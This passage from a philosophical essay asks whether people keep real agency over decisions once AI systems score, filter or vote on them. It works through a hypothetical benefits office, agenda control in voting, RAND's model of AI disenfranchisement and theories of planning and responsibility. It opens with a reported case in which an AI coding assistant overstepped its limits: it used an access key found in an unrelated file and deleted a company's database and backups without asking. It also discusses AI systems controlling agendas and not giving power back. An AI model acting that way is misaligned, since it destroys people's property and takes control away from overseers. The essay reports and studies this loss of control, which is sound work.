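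People may have almost no time to interrupt a system. In April 2026, an AI software assistant at a company called PocketOS met a login error, found an access key in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's customer database and every backup. This took nine seconds, according to The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary from a Christian advocacy outlet. The founder had the authority to stop the deletion, but nobody asked him. The database turned out to be recoverable, but that was luck and did not result from his authority over the system.

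Most losses of custody are less dramatic. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission forum, describes a user who tells an assistant to handle her inbox for the week. The assistant sends a reply that commits her to a financial arrangement. She authorised the assistant but did not make that decision, and she could not veto a message she had not seen. Valente would reserve some acts for people, including binding contracts and irreversible medical decisions, regardless of what the user has agreed to. He does not think she should approve every message, because she would soon stop reading them.

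Taken literally, the definition of custody makes it too easy a test of agency. Carla can veto any refusal before it takes effect, so she would have custody of all 200 files. But hn.cbp denies that approval is custody, because people who come after the system in the process can intervene only within narrow limits set by others. Carla can reverse a single result but cannot halt the scoring. This suggests that custody must include power over the system as well as over single results.

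Even that is not enough, because an electrician who can cut the power to the building could stop every decision the office makes without deciding who gets the benefit. Stopping the system also doesn't help the woman from the refuge, who still has no money. Of the three powers in the definition, the power to reclaim a decision would help her most. But whoever reclaims a decision must be able to make it, which requires some of the understanding that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

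### How the order of votes can settle the result

People can also lose power over a result even when they vote on it freely and know exactly what they are voting for. The proof comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century.

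Imagine that three board members at the claims office, Petra, Quinn and Rosa, must decide how to handle claims from people who have changed address twice. They can keep Ana's rule (A), drop it (B), or send each of these claims to an investigator (C). Petra wants quick decisions and dislikes investigations. Quinn is most afraid of refusing people in need, and Rosa is most afraid of fraud.

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
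|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | A | B | C |
| Quinn | B | C | A |
| Rosa | C | A | B |

In a vote between A and B, Petra and Rosa choose A. Between B and C, Petra and Quinn choose B. Between C and A, Quinn and Rosa choose C. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

Now suppose a chair, who has no vote, puts two options to the board first and then puts the winner against the remaining one.

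| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option the chair holds back until the final vote always wins. The members understand all three options, nobody lies to them, and a majority supports the result in the final vote. But the chair decides whether the woman from the refuge gets her money, by choosing which option to hold back.

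The members could try to defend themselves by voting tactically. When the chair starts with A against B, Petra can see that A would go on to lose to C, her last choice. If she votes for B instead, B wins both rounds. But if all three members look ahead, the three orders in the table produce B, C and A respectively, so a chair who expects tactical voting can still get any result he likes.

This depends on the members' preferences forming a circle. If one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, it wins whatever the order of the votes, and the chair can stop it only by leaving it off the ballot. A seller can exploit the same kind of circle by choosing which pair to offer. In *Democracy and rationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a group buying uniforms prefers blue to red, green to blue and red to green. A salesperson could charge a small fee for each "trade up" and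 bring the group back to the colour it started with, though according to the post, real people would probably notice.

### People removed, AIs added and options filtered

Software increasingly does part of the chair's job. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government and has to ensure that decisions are not delegated to AI, discusses public consultations. Somebody has to sort the responses into themes, and the themes affect which policies look reasonable to whoever makes the final decision. If AI does the sorting, it takes over part of that decision too. A different policy outcome with AI would not by itself prove this, benjosaur adds, since two teams of civil servants might also reach different conclusions. A better test would be whether the spread of outcomes changes over many consultations.

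The broader worry is that many small changes of this kind add up. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental improvements in AI could undermine people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory to propose a way to measure such a loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND.

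Moon and Boudreaux model a decision process by its "decisive coalitions", the groups that can secure an outcome if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

For example, when the board decides by majority, any two of its three members form a minimal coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all of them human. Suppose the office adds two AI systems and gives each a vote. A majority is now three out of five, which makes ten minimal coalitions, nine of which contain at least one AI. Petra, Quinn and Rosa can still get their way if they all agree, but if they split two to one, the AIs decide the outcome whenever they vote together.

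Moon and Boudreaux call this "AI enfranchisement". In "human disenfranchisement", an organisation has fewer people making decisions. In "AI agenda control", AI shapes which options reach the people who vote, as the chair did by choosing the order. Someone who examined only the final vote would still find three people deciding by majority. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three mechanisms because people do not know about the options that AI has excluded.

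At the end of the process, the model has a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This is not necessarily sinister, since a jury that must be unanimous also has one minimal coalition, made up of all its members. The important questions are who is in the coalition and whether anyone else could change the arrangement. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to change it: the AIs in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and AIs embedded in many institutions would be costly and complicated to remove. The last two could apply well before the end state, while people still had every formal power.

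The main concern, as in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is a loss that people cannot reverse. If two offices now simply follow the score, but only one could put someone like Ben back at the desk next month, that office is in a much better position.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as developers already test models for cyber and biological risks. The warning signs would include how often people override recommendations, how much time they have, and how many tasks the AI handles. Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters, and want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

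The proposal for a minimum presence is the weakest of these, because an office could meet it by hiring more people like Carla. Override rates are also ambiguous, since few overrides may mean either that nobody is checking or that the system is usually right. Testing whether people could take over again seems more useful, because the office would have to find somebody who, unlike Carla, could decide claims without the score.

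### The objection that someone frames every choice

People who vote on a ballot or order from a menu choose among options that someone else has set. Ana also worked within limits set by others, since a law had defined the benefit and earlier officials had decided what to record about claimants. If agency belongs to whoever frames the choice, it seems to pass from Ana to those officials, then to whoever taught them what fraud looks like, and so on until nobody has it.

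Walton replies that an author need not be original. A manager can take her idea of merit from her culture and still be its author if she recognises it as a choice and answers for it. We can ask her why she prefers this idea to another, and she may find that she has no good reason and change her mind. A language model will also change its answer if somebody argues with it, but Walton thinks that nobody is there to answer for the change. He accepts that many organisations failed this test long before AI, but he thinks fluent software makes it easier to fail and harder to notice the failure.

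This reply works well for a manager, who can be asked. For a public decision, it seems to require that the people affected can find out who set the options and get those options reopened. Petra, Quinn and Rosa could demand a say in the order of the votes. They would then also need a way to settle the order, but the chair could no longer decide the matter unnoticed.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests how a larger group might do this for AI. It matches each choice made in developing a machine-learning system with a known problem in voting theory, so that existing voting methods can guide a collective decision. Claimants could then vote on whether changes of address should count against them. Somebody would still have to draw up the questions, but claimants would have more chance to challenge them than they do now.

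### Authorship and continuity

The authorship view agrees with the continuity view that the criteria matter, and that approving a result adds little if one had no part in setting them. But Petra, Quinn and Rosa are a problem for the continuity view, because the chair still picks the winner even though they understand the options and have full authority to decide. This would be true even if Ana had taught them everything she knew.

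The two views also disagree about whether it matters how a person came by the rules. Adoption, in Walton's sense, looks a little like inheritance, because the doctor takes her standards from a profession that already had them. But if Ben learned every rule and its purpose from Ana and never asked himself whether he agreed, he would have inherited her understanding without becoming an author. Someone who found the rules in a filing cabinet, thought them through and put her name to them could be an author without having had a teacher.

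Authorship still requires a good deal of understanding, because power over the options gives a person agency only if she knows roughly what they are. A chair who did not know what A, B and C stood for could set the order of the votes, but he could not use it to get the policy he wanted.

### Authors and vetoes in the claims office

Ana wrote the criteria, so on the authorship view she has agency over the standards behind every refusal, though not over checking and accepting each file. She can't interrupt a particular refusal unless somebody brings it to her, and once she retires she can't reclaim anything.

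Ben has agency on both tests if he has made Ana's criteria his own and can use his override in time. Carla is not an author, because she neither chose the criteria nor checks the score against anything. She can veto each file, so on a literal reading of hn.cbp's definition she has agency in 200 decisions a day. On the more plausible reading she has none, since she cannot stop the scoring or take over the decision, and each override takes her 40 minutes.

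On this view, whether Dov has agency depends on his job. As an archivist he has none, however much he knows. Suppose the office puts him in charge of the criteria, and he reviews them, keeps those he can defend and rewrites the address rule. He then has agency, no matter who taught him, because he has become the author of the criteria and can reverse a decision when the score is wrong.

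## Must the understanding be unbroken over time?

If the claims office puts Dov in charge of the criteria, it again has somebody who understands them. But nobody there understood them between Ben's departure and Dov's work in the archive, and on the two stronger versions of the continuity view, that gap ended the office's agency over the system. Continuous understanding is a demanding requirement. A man building a house is still building it while he sleeps, and even when he has to check his notes to remember why he ordered thicker glass for the north windows. Whether an office can keep its agency through similar gaps depends on what makes a long activity a single activity.

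### Plans that refer to one another

The American philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that plans provide most of the connection between a person's actions over time. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) gives the example of earning a law degree. A woman who decides to do this does not have to decide again every morning. She then faces further questions, such as how to pay the fees, and her plan rules out some of the possible answers, such as a job abroad. Her plans for today refer to what she decided last year and what she intends to do next year. If she switches from criminal law to tort law, she breaks the links between some of her smaller plans, but the larger plan still connects her years of study.

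People can break these links without acting thoughtlessly. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves, although he never thinks either duty outweighs the other. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself at both times. But he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

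Bratman also requires people to govern themselves at the "relevant times" along the way. Ulysses ties himself to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without going to them. His plan succeeds, but the rope controls him while they sing, so Bratman counts this as managing himself, not governing himself.

None of this requires understanding at every step. Plans are useful partly because they let people stop thinking about the reasons behind them. For an office, understanding is plausibly needed only when somebody has to make a choice that the plan leaves open, or decide whether the plan still makes sense. Between those times, it seems to be enough that somebody can take up the plan again.

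Bratman compares a person who carries out a plan with several people who act together. Someone might decide in the afternoon how to answer a difficult question at an evening interview, intending to follow through, and then fill in the details that evening to fit her plan. The comparison is only partial, because two people can influence each other, whereas nothing she does in the evening can affect the afternoon. In the same way, Dov can only fit his work to what Ana left behind, while Ben could question her about the address rule, and she might have changed it after hearing him. But everyone has this one-way relation to their own past, and Bratman thinks that people can still govern themselves over time. So Dov does not lose agency merely because Ana cannot answer him.

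### Continuity without a view of the whole

The philosopher Luca Ferrero argues in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (2022) that continuity alone does not produce this kind of agency. He describes a pigeon that pecks at one seed after another. It may peck for an hour and end up better fed, but it responds only to the seeds nearby. A builder, by contrast, has to fit each step into a conception of the whole house. An office that processes one file after another for thirty years could have the same kind of continuity as the pigeon's pecking.

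Continuity also allows people to change completely. Ferrero adapts Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who is a socialist in his youth and expects to lose his ideals. If he changes slowly, he could still support some of his early projects in middle age, and some of his middle-aged projects in old age, but none from his youth. The same could happen in an office where Ana teaches Ben, Ben teaches his successor, and so on. Even if every lesson went reasonably well, the tenth official might share none of Ana's reasons.

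Ferrero holds that a person has to take up her earlier plan as her own when the time comes, and that being the same person does not compel her to do so. She may remember exactly why she made the plan and still reject it.

It is less clear how much she must understand at each step. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, describes a unified activity as one in which the agent takes every step with the overall structure in view and continues to endorse the original reasons for it. Read strictly, this rules out gaps in understanding. But Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, defends acting on a past decision without reconsidering the reasons. The decision gives a person a reason to set other considerations aside and do as she decided. She may rely on it if she was competent when she made it, is no better placed to think about the matter now, and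 finds that it reflects her current values. She must also reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she thought it through again in conditions as good. She does not need to remember the reasoning if she has a reliable record of the decision. She may need the decision more when she is tired or rushed, because she then thinks less well than she did when she made it.

Carla is certainly rushed, so this argument seems to give her a reason to follow Ana's rule instead of improvising. But Ferrero's conditions concern one person's decisions, and even if they extend to a successor, Carla cannot tell whether the rule would still seem right if it were reconsidered.

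It is also uncertain whether forgetting a reason breaks any rule of rationality. Ferrero (2012) points out in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* that the standard examples of such rules concern attitudes a person holds at the same time. For instance, someone who intends to do something and believes a certain step is necessary should also intend to take that step. Ferrero thinks it is not obvious whether any such rules link attitudes across time. Anyone who thinks that rationality, and not just good office practice, requires unbroken understanding would have to find such a link.

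### Ben and Dov decide the same files

Suppose the office gives Ben and Dov the same 50 files, and neither sees the other's decisions. Both pay the woman from the refuge, and both pay a family who moved twice because of a flood, an exception Ana never mentioned. When the city bans short lets, both recommend dropping the address rule, for the same reason. Dov therefore shows the same understanding of the rule as Ben, and it is hard to find anything Ben controls that Dov does not.

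Inheritance therefore does not seem necessary for control. But the example assumes that Dov succeeds, and judging by Naur's programmers, many people in his position would fail. How often people recover lost knowledge is an empirical question.

Something may still be missing if Dov has thought of a good reason for the address rule that was never Ana's. Ferrero imagines agents who exist only for a moment but can plan for a distant future. A later agent might rediscover an earlier one's plan, receive it from the agent just before, or read it in a public record. But later agents might also carry on the plan for reasons that its author never endorsed or expected, and it would then succeed partly by accident. Ben is therefore the safer choice if the office wants to continue Ana's project, but the difference doesn't matter if the office only wants somebody who can decide who should get the benefit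 and defend his reasons.

### An officer with sealed orders

A naval officer receives sealed orders to open at sea. She is to keep her ship in a certain position for two nights with all its lights on, then return to port. The orders give no reason. A week later she learns that the ship was drawing attention away from a rescue along the coast.

In this version the admiral who wrote the orders understood their purpose throughout, so the example shows only that the person who acts need not be the one who understands. Suppose instead that the admiral dies as the ship leaves port, and the only account of the plan is in his safe. For two nights nobody alive knows why the ship is there. Then a colleague opens the safe, finds the account and confirms that the ship should return. It would be strange to say that the navy lost control of the operation and then regained it, since nothing happened in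 the meantime that required anyone to know the reason.

Now suppose a fishing boat sends a distress call on the second night. The officer has to decide whether to leave her position, which depends partly on what she would put at risk by leaving. Her orders do not settle the question, and she cannot reach anyone who knows their purpose, so the gap in her understanding matters. Such a gap seems tolerable only until a decision depends on the missing knowledge.

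The officer can hear the distress call and knows that her orders did not mention it. Carla lacks this advantage because the file of the woman from the refuge looks like all the others, so she never finds out that she has reached a choice of this kind.

The orders also came from somebody else, which limits how much of the operation was the officer's own. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss a person who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch, and at noon goes out to buy it without reconsidering. Some philosophers worry that she is merely obeying her earlier self. Nefsky and Tenenbaum see no problem, because she is the same agent at noon as at breakfast and is acting on an intention she freely formed. Their answer would seem to apply to the officer too if she had written the orders herself and forgotten the reason. But it does not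 apply to a successor like Ben, because Ana's decision is not his until he adopts it as his own.

### A mistaken theory, faithfully taught

Suppose instead that Ana was wrong about the fraud. The fraudsters did use short-let flats, but each gave the office a single false address and kept to it, while the people who moved often were honest. Ana taught her theory to Ben, who taught it to his successor. Four officials later, everyone in the office can explain the address rule, apply it to a new case and say when it should change. The explanation has been passed on without a break, but any fraudster the rule has caught was caught by chance.

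For many centuries, European physicians taught their pupils that illness came from an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and they drew blood to correct it. Each generation learned the theory from people who understood it, but bloodletting gave physicians very little power to cure anyone.

A defender of continuity could reply that the officials have agency and have simply made a mistake. This is fair, because they do decide whom to pay, for reasons they understand. But the rule exists to stop fraud, and they have no control over fraud, however faithfully each official taught the next. Handing down the rule is therefore not enough for the control people want from it. The officials would also have to compare the rule with its results and be willing to drop it.

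Handing the theory down may even make the mistake harder to notice, since every newcomer hears it from a colleague who is sure of it. Dov, reading the old files without a teacher, might notice that none of the fraudsters had changed address.

### Whether responsibility depends on history

The continuity view's best reply is that Ben and Dov's matching decisions on the 50 files don't settle the matter, even if the two would always agree. Two people who are exactly alike now may still differ in how far their actions are their own. Philosophers disagree about whether such people can differ in moral responsibility.

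The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a person's responsibility depends only on the present structure of her will. On his account, she is responsible when she acts on desires she identifies with, which are roughly those she wants to act on. A drug addict identifies with his craving if he is glad of it, but not if he hates it. Alfred Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) quotes Frankfurt calling it "irrelevant" how a person's actions and identifications came about.

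In Mele's best-known counterexample, an academic named Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase her values overnight and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she examines her new values, she fully endorses them.

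Mele thinks that Ann is responsible for working as she does but that Beth, at least at first, is not, although the two are now alike in every way that Frankfurt considers relevant. He therefore denies that a person's "internal condition" always settles whether she is responsible. He uses the term for everything true of her mind at a given time, excluding how it came to be so. He expects most people to judge Beth the same way if a brain tumour had caused the change in her, so the problem is not just that the dean manipulated her.

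Fischer and Ravizza also think history matters, because guidance control depends on whether a person has made the process behind her action her own. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes "bypassing views", on which Beth's new values are a problem because she acquired them in a way that bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.

Frankfurt disagreed. He accepted that someone whom a manipulator controls from moment to moment is only a puppet, but he held that a person who receives a whole new character is responsible for what she does with it. He reasoned that nobody controls the circumstances that first form them, yet people are still responsible for their actions. Michael McKenna defends Frankfurt's position in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), arguing that its critics have not discredited it. Beth's case is hard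 to dismiss, but anyone who excuses her because she did not choose her starting point must explain why this does not excuse everyone else.

### Other people's past or one's own

If Frankfurt is right, the continuity view's reply fails, because Ben and Dov understand the criteria equally well and both stand behind them. If his critics are right, history matters, but the history they mean is a person's own. They want to know whether Beth's values developed through her own thinking, and they don't require her to have learned them from somebody who already had them. Beth's case went wrong because she got her values from Ann about as directly as anyone could.

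Dov does well by this standard because he came to understand the criteria by reading, guessing and checking his guesses, and nobody bypassed his judgment. Ben does equally well if he thought about what Ana told him, but less well if he just accepted it.

Fischer's dispute with Derk Pereboom illustrates the same point. Pereboom describes a man called Plum, whom other people cause to act wrongly. In one version they manipulate him as he acts, and in another they design him at the start of his life and then leave him alone. As Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if he was only designed, but not if he is being manipulated, because then the process behind his act is not his own. So even on a historical view, a person can come to own what others gave her at the start.

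A defender of continuity can treat the office as the agent. Its past includes what Ana and Ben did there, so when Ana teaches Ben, the office is in a sense remembering. This seems the most promising use of the historical argument, and it supports requiring that the criteria come from the office's own deliberation. If a supplier replaced the criteria in an overnight software update, and the staff found the new ones sensible the next morning, the office would be in Beth's position. But the argument does not favour teaching over records. A person who consults her diary draws on her own past, and Ferrero lets a reliable record stand in for memory. An office that sends Dov to its own archive does much the same.

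### Understanding in time to act

Another of Frankfurt's examples suggests a requirement that is weaker than continuity and easier to defend. As Carter recounts, Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he may never intervene. Frankfurt thought the driver was still guiding the car, because he was prepared to intervene if necessary and able to do so fairly effectively.

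Understanding can work in a similar way. Nobody has to think about the purpose of the address rule while routine files go through. But when a decision depends on that purpose, somebody must notice, know or find out what the purpose is, and have the authority to act before it is too late. A rough test is:

time to notice + time to recover the understanding + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

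Suppose the woman from the refuge will lose her room 30 days after the office refuses her claim. If a weekly check brings up her file, and Ben explains the rule in an hour, and the office pays her the next day, then the gap in understanding has done no lasting harm. If Dov first needs six weeks in the archive, he will be too late to save her room, however well he then understands the rule. The office could avoid this by having him do the reading in advance, or by paying her provisionally while he does it.

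The time people have to understand a situation before they must act varies widely. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, an essay from the early debate on driverless cars, mentions simulator experiments in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road. A typical accident requires a reaction within one or two seconds, so the driver must already understand the situation when the danger arises. Staff in a benefits office may have weeks to understand a case before they must act.

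Authority over the criteria may need to be more continuous than understanding of them. In an article on "agentic" AI, Peter Kahl argues that the kind of agency relevant to responsibility responds to the need to preserve "a unified locus of evaluative authority" across incompatible futures. For the claims office, this suggests a permanent post whose holder can reopen the criteria, but it doesn't imply that each holder must have learned them from the previous one.

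The hardest delay to limit is the time people take to notice a problem. The office might have a complete archive and an excellent archivist but never discover that it was refusing women who had left refuges, because nobody knew enough about the rule to suspect it. Somebody therefore has to understand enough at all times to recognise a file that does not fit. The continuity view is right about that much, but once Dov has done his reading, that person could be either him or Ben.

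## Whose understanding counts?

The claims office depends on a statute, a payments system and medical guidelines as well as Ana's criteria, and nobody in the building could explain all of them. The same is true of every modern institution, yet people seem to govern these institutions, which is the strongest objection to requiring understanding at all. Anyone who still wants to require it has to say how much of it can be left to other people, and what happens when those people cannot be reached.

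### Believing what one cannot check

The American philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but life is too short to look into them all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, and puts the reason in a formula:

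B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p.

B's reasons for the belief are about A, for instance that A has spent years studying the question. B may be unable to repeat A's work, judge it or even follow it. If this inability made B's belief irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layman can raise an objection, but only the experts can tell whether it is a good one, and he can compare experts only by asking other experts. He can reasonably ask whether an expert is lying or has a stake in the answer. Hardwig thinks such questions matter more coming from a layman than from a colleague, who could test the argument instead.

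Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. None could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require, because they were all experimentalists. Hardwig says that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knower is the community and the physicists can say only "we know".

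This is a good argument against requiring each official to understand everything she acts on. But Hardwig is writing about belief, and his argument creates a problem for the authority view. If Carla has good reason to think the score is more reliable than her own judgment, she should always follow it, and she could never rationally use her right to overrule it.

His formula also requires the chain of appeals to authority to end with somebody who has the evidence. Carla's chain runs through Ben to Ana, who did have reasons for the address rule. While those reasons hold, Carla may rationally trust the rule even after Ben and Ana have left. Once the city bans short lets, those reasons no longer hold, and nobody still in the chain can tell her.

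### Groups that act for their own reasons

Perhaps the office itself can understand the decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent. It must have goals, form views about the world, and be able to act on both with reasonable consistency. Its views need not match those of its members.

Suppose Petra, Quinn and Rosa hear an appeal. The office must pay if the claimant lives in the district, has no other income and applied on time.

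| | Lives in the district? | No other income? | Applied in time? | Should the office pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quinn | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rosa | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member would refuse the claim. But if they vote on each of the three conditions and let the results decide the claim, the office pays. It then has a consistent set of reasons for a decision that no member supports.

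Some theorists prefer to describe what individuals do together. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which people synchronise their intentions. The present question does not depend on which account is right, because even if the panel is an agent, Petra, Quinn and Rosa each know what the three conditions mean, and any of them could explain to the claimant why the office paid.

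If all three were replaced with software that answered the same questions and combined the answers in the same way, the office would be just as consistent, and on List and Pettit's conditions it might still be an agent. List (2021) tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions. So an office can be an agent without any human agency in what it decides. For the agency to be human, people in the group have to supply some of the understanding.

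A group can divide understanding among its members, but they have to be able to combine it. The physicists did this when a few of them drafted the paper and the team met to argue about how they had analysed the data. In the claims office, one official might know about fraud in short-let flats and another about women's refuges. If they never talk and neither sees the other's files, the office will refuse the woman from the refuge, even though its staff together know enough to pay her.

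### Knowing that a refusal is wrong

People get most of their knowledge from others, but an official who lacks understanding may find it harder to get that from a colleague. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) explains why. If a trustworthy friend correctly tells you that eating meat is wrong, you may come to know that it is wrong but still not see why.

For Hills, understanding why something is wrong consists of six abilities. Suppose the office is wrong to refuse the woman from the refuge because she moved to escape violence. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can conclude that the refusal is wrong when told that the woman was fleeing violence, and can give that reason when told that the refusal is wrong. They can also draw the conclusion and give the reason in a similar case, such as that of the family who moved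 twice because of a flood.

If Ben tells Carla to pay the woman and gives the reason, Carla knows what to do and why. But she may still refuse the family from the flood, because a person can learn one reason without learning to recognise similar ones. Hills compares understanding to knowing how to swim, which people learn through practice and seldom from being told.

She still allows that people may sometimes take such things on trust. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it except in blatant cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist. Carla is in much the same position. Until she can judge for herself, she will treat claimants better by doing what Ben says.

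Hills's account does not clearly support the continuity view. It denies that Dov can simply read Ana's understanding off a page, but it also denies that Ben could simply receive it from her. He had to practise on files while she corrected him. Dov can practise too, on old claims whose outcomes the office has since checked, though he will probably make more mistakes before he notices them.

### What a good explanation can do

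*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects the contrast between knowledge and understanding. It argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that the abilities Hills describes leave out the importance of first-hand experience. An official who had once lived in a refuge might recognise such a file at once but be quite bad at explaining why.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding if it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. Carla defers if she writes down "pay people leaving refuges" without questioning it. She cooperates if she asks Ben whether the same applies to someone leaving prison, disagrees with his answer, and makes him explain what the two cases have in common.

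Hills (2019), in a later paper also called *Moral testimony*, drew a similar line herself between teaching by "transmission", which gives the pupil second-hand knowledge, and teaching by "propagation", which gives her first-hand knowledge. The two sides are closer than they look. They can both accept that Carla would learn a good deal from an afternoon of argument with Ben and rather little from a memo. They can still disagree about whether the afternoon gives her understanding or only a good start on the practice that will, but for an office this matters less than whether anyone is available to argue with.

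### Losses that leave no human holder

Some human understanding is always being lost. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, consider this as an objection to their view that science should preserve human understanding. They answer that when individuals stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers, teachers or others whom anyone could still question. AI, they argue, can take over a task and leave no human who understands it.

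They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the result, whereas AI can also do the checking and criticism that people would have used to find its errors. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a machine can check. Such a proof may be correct even if nobody knows the idea behind it.

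Heidari and Mohseni do not want people to ignore such results. They want papers to label a finding "verified" until members of the field can explain, defend and contest it, and only then call it "understood". Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and patients were right to accept it. In a paper they cite, Ortmann argues that relying on AI requires only that people have established its reliability. This seems nearly right for a drug that has passed its trials. But an office might establish that its score is correct for 95% of claims while nearly everyone who has left a refuge is in the other 5%. Last year's figure is also little guide to how accurate the score will be after short lets disappear.

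Their argument shows only that AI *can* leave no person who understands the decisions. Ana's rules do not have this problem yet, because she has retired but someone could still call her and ask about them. If the office had trained a neural network on its old files, there might never have been anyone who understood how it decided.

Understanding held only by the AI system does not seem to be enough. Heidari and Mohseni allow that communities decide whom to count as members and have changed their minds before. But even if scientists came to count AI systems as colleagues, a society in which only those systems understood anything could not contest or correct what it was doing. The same seems true of the claims office, where people have to be able to use the understanding to change the decision.

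### What citizens keep when they delegate

Voters also hand over decisions that they could not make themselves. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts this comparison and draws a condition from it. Representative government works because citizens can still criticise, organise against and replace their representatives, with help from journalists, courts, schools and opposition parties. A country whose citizens had lost those capacities would be "democratic only in name".

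Yao assumes an AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone gives it a goal, so the argument does not depend on the errors of today's systems. Carla's office could be one example. A public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule takes the form it does. Yao calls the general problem "capacity dissolution": decisions keep arriving while people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair them. The first signs often look like improvements, such as faster classifications and tidier reports.

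A few specialists are therefore not enough. They could keep the system running and still leave claimants with no usable way to get reasons or a remedy. Yao wants some people to be able to build the systems and others to interpret them, caseworkers to have enough judgment of their own not to approve outputs automatically, and the people affected to be able to mount a challenge. Yao does not want everyone to become an expert. This division of understanding explains why a minister can answer for a department he does not understand. Members of parliament, reporters and his own officials understand different parts of it and can make trouble for him.

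Voters who know little about policy can still remove a government because another party is waiting to take over, but an office can remove its scoring system only if somebody still knows how to decide claims without it. The comparison is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. Yao's paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how many offices could remove their systems.

### Knots that nobody can read

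Good records do not remove the need for human understanding. The Incas kept records on khipus, bundles of knotted cords. Many survive, but the people who could read them fluently did not pass on the skill. Tallam (2026) warns in *The Khipu Problem* that AI systems could leave similarly unreadable records. An organisation may keep every prompt, approval and model version and still be unable to tell which ones belonged to a particular decision, or on whose authority it was made.

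Tallam, who works for an AI company, distinguishes three problems with evidence. It may be missing, as when the office has lost Ana's note on the address rule. It may be ambiguous, as when the log shows that Carla approved a refusal at 11.42 but not whether she thought about it. Or it may be "structurally unreadable", meaning that the reader has plenty of records but cannot tell what would count as an answer. People can search for missing evidence and argue about ambiguous evidence. If evidence is unreadable, Tallam thinks the system should block or restrict the action, or send it for fuller review.

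Tallam's remedy counts against the continuity view, although the example at first seems to support it, since the cords survived and the teaching did not. Records have "interpretive continuity" if a later reader can recover who asked for what, under which authority and on what evidence, without relying on anyone's local memory. Tallam advises designers to write for future outsiders, such as a court or a new team, and Dov is one of these outsiders.

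In the early 20th century Leland Locke, an American historian of mathematics, discovered that many khipus record numbers in base ten. Scholars can therefore read the quantities, but they often cannot tell what the Incas were counting. Dov might similarly work out what the address rule does to a score long before he learns what worried Ana.

### Dividing understanding by role

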